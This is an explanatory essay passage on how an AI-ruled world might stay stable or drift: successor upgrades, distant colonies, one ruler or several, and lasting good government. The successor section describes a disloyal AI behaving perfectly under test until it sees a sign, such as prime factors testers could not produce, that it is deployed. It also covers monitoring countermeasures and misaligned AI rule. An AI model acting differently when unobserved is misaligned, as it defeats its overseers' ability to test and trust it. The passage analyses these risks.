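The ruling AI may eventually want a more capable successor. If it builds one, it will have to judge the goals of a mind that can outthink it, which is the same problem human developers face now.

Even a small risk that an upgrade will change the ruler's goals adds up over many upgrades. If each new version has a 1 percent chance of having different goals from the last, there is an even chance that the goals will have changed at least once after 69 upgrades. An AI that upgraded once a month would reach that point in less than six years.

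Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each version only slightly more capable than the one before, and having many copies of the old version check the new one's decisions. They admit that testers couldn't create some situations. For example, multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but working out the primes from the result can be practically impossible. A disloyal successor could behave perfectly until it saw the two prime factors of some well-known enormous number. It would then know that it wasn't in a test, because its testers couldn't have found them. The old version could respond by supervising its successor closely whenever anything so unusual turned up, or by reading its thoughts for signs of such a plan.

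The ruler could also stop upgrading. Caplan notes that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that forbids only dangerous changes, and a government with no rivals can stagnate safely. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth if it gave up growth and new technology. It could also ban philosophy to prevent good arguments from changing anyone's mind.

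But stagnation suits some goals much better than others. An AI that wants to preserve a particular religion, or its own position, may lose little by stagnating. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would give up most of the paperclips it could ever make, so it would have a strong reason to accept some risk and build a better successor.

### Governing at a distance

A ruling AI that spread to other stars would have trouble supervising its colonies. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take more than eight years. Between opposite sides of the galaxy, it could take around 200,000 years. A colony that began to drift from its ruler's goals could therefore act freely for a very long time before the ruler found out.

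More colonies also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of 1,000 colonies has a 0.1 percent chance of changing its goals in a given century, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry exactly the same values, and rules for resolving differences when two colonies met again. A ruler that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby stars and stay in touch with them. One disloyal colony wouldn't necessarily threaten the others. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, the rest could remain as they were, although the ruler would no longer be a singleton.

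Both sides agree that contact with aliens could end an otherwise permanent regime. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues think the first meeting is probably billions of years away.

### One ruler or several?

If a lack of rivals makes a bad government last, it seems safer to have several powers. In 2008 Caplan roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. He doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, because he didn't think it could keep the technology to itself for long enough.

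80,000 Hours, which advises people who want careers working on large global problems, also considers permanent rule hard to achieve. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

The main argument for concentrating control is that superintelligent AI could invent new weapons. A world with a hundred separately controlled superintelligences would be safe only if none of their owners ever built a weapon that the others couldn't stop. Each owner might also strike early, fearing what the others were building. Preventing this could require monitoring every laboratory and data centre on Earth, and whoever did the monitoring would have much of a singleton's power. The owners might be able to share that power, for instance by jointly running monitoring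 AIs that they had all inspected and that reported only forbidden weapons. Nobody has yet shown in detail how this would work.

Some people also hope that a secure ruler would be kinder. Past rulers often mistreated people because they feared a revolt or wanted something people had, as Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. A person who commanded a loyal superintelligence would have much less to fear and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. With centuries to reflect and an honest adviser, they might gradually become more generous. But a ruler who enjoyed cruelty would be just as secure, and one who disliked honest advice could tell the AI to stop giving it.

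This hope depends on the ruler already having some sympathy for other people, as most humans do. If a misaligned AI places no value on human welfare, making it feel safe won't change that. It would have one less reason to harm humans, because it wouldn't fear what they might do, but feeling safe wouldn't give it any reason to leave them the land and energy they need.

Having several rulers wouldn't guarantee that change remained possible either. MacAskill points out that a single country could use AI to enforce its constitution permanently within its own borders, and that two countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them. If weapons technology made defence much easier than attack, each ruler might be safe in its own territory forever. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states could be very stable, as in Orwell's *1984*, because none would make the others look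 bad. He thinks such a system would be at more risk if states broke up, since each new country would be another that might liberalise.

Trying to prevent lock-in has a similar risk. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a company from dominating a market, and suggested that humanity might spend centuries reflecting before making irreversible choices. He accepts that this is paradoxical, since it means locking in some institutions to avoid locking in values. Hanson answers that any body powerful enough to enforce such rules could lock in its own values.

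### Lasting and good

A stable government can be terrible, as Stalin's and Mao's were when they were most secure, but it can also be good. Finnveden and colleagues say people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and they think some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from taking over. They suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. Its AIs would enforce election results as faithfully as a dictator's AIs would enforce his orders.

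If a ruling AI protects humans, every source of drift in this section threatens them. If it is hostile to humans, drift might be their best hope, but most of the goals it could drift towards would probably also be incompatible with human survival.

A very stable ruler would also have less reason to eliminate dissenting AIs. Finnveden and colleagues note that human dictators censor ideas because they depend on supporters who might come to believe those ideas. A ruler whose AIs were reliably loyal could let everyone else say what they liked, as long as nobody could build a dangerous weapon or become a rival power. MacAskill thinks a future dictator would more likely design citizens to approve of the regime, and so wouldn't need to watch them.

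The exception is a ruler whose AIs are loyal only because they haven't heard certain arguments. Such a ruler would have to silence any AI that might make those arguments, even one with no power. A purge of powerless critics would therefore suggest that the ruler didn't trust its enforcers.
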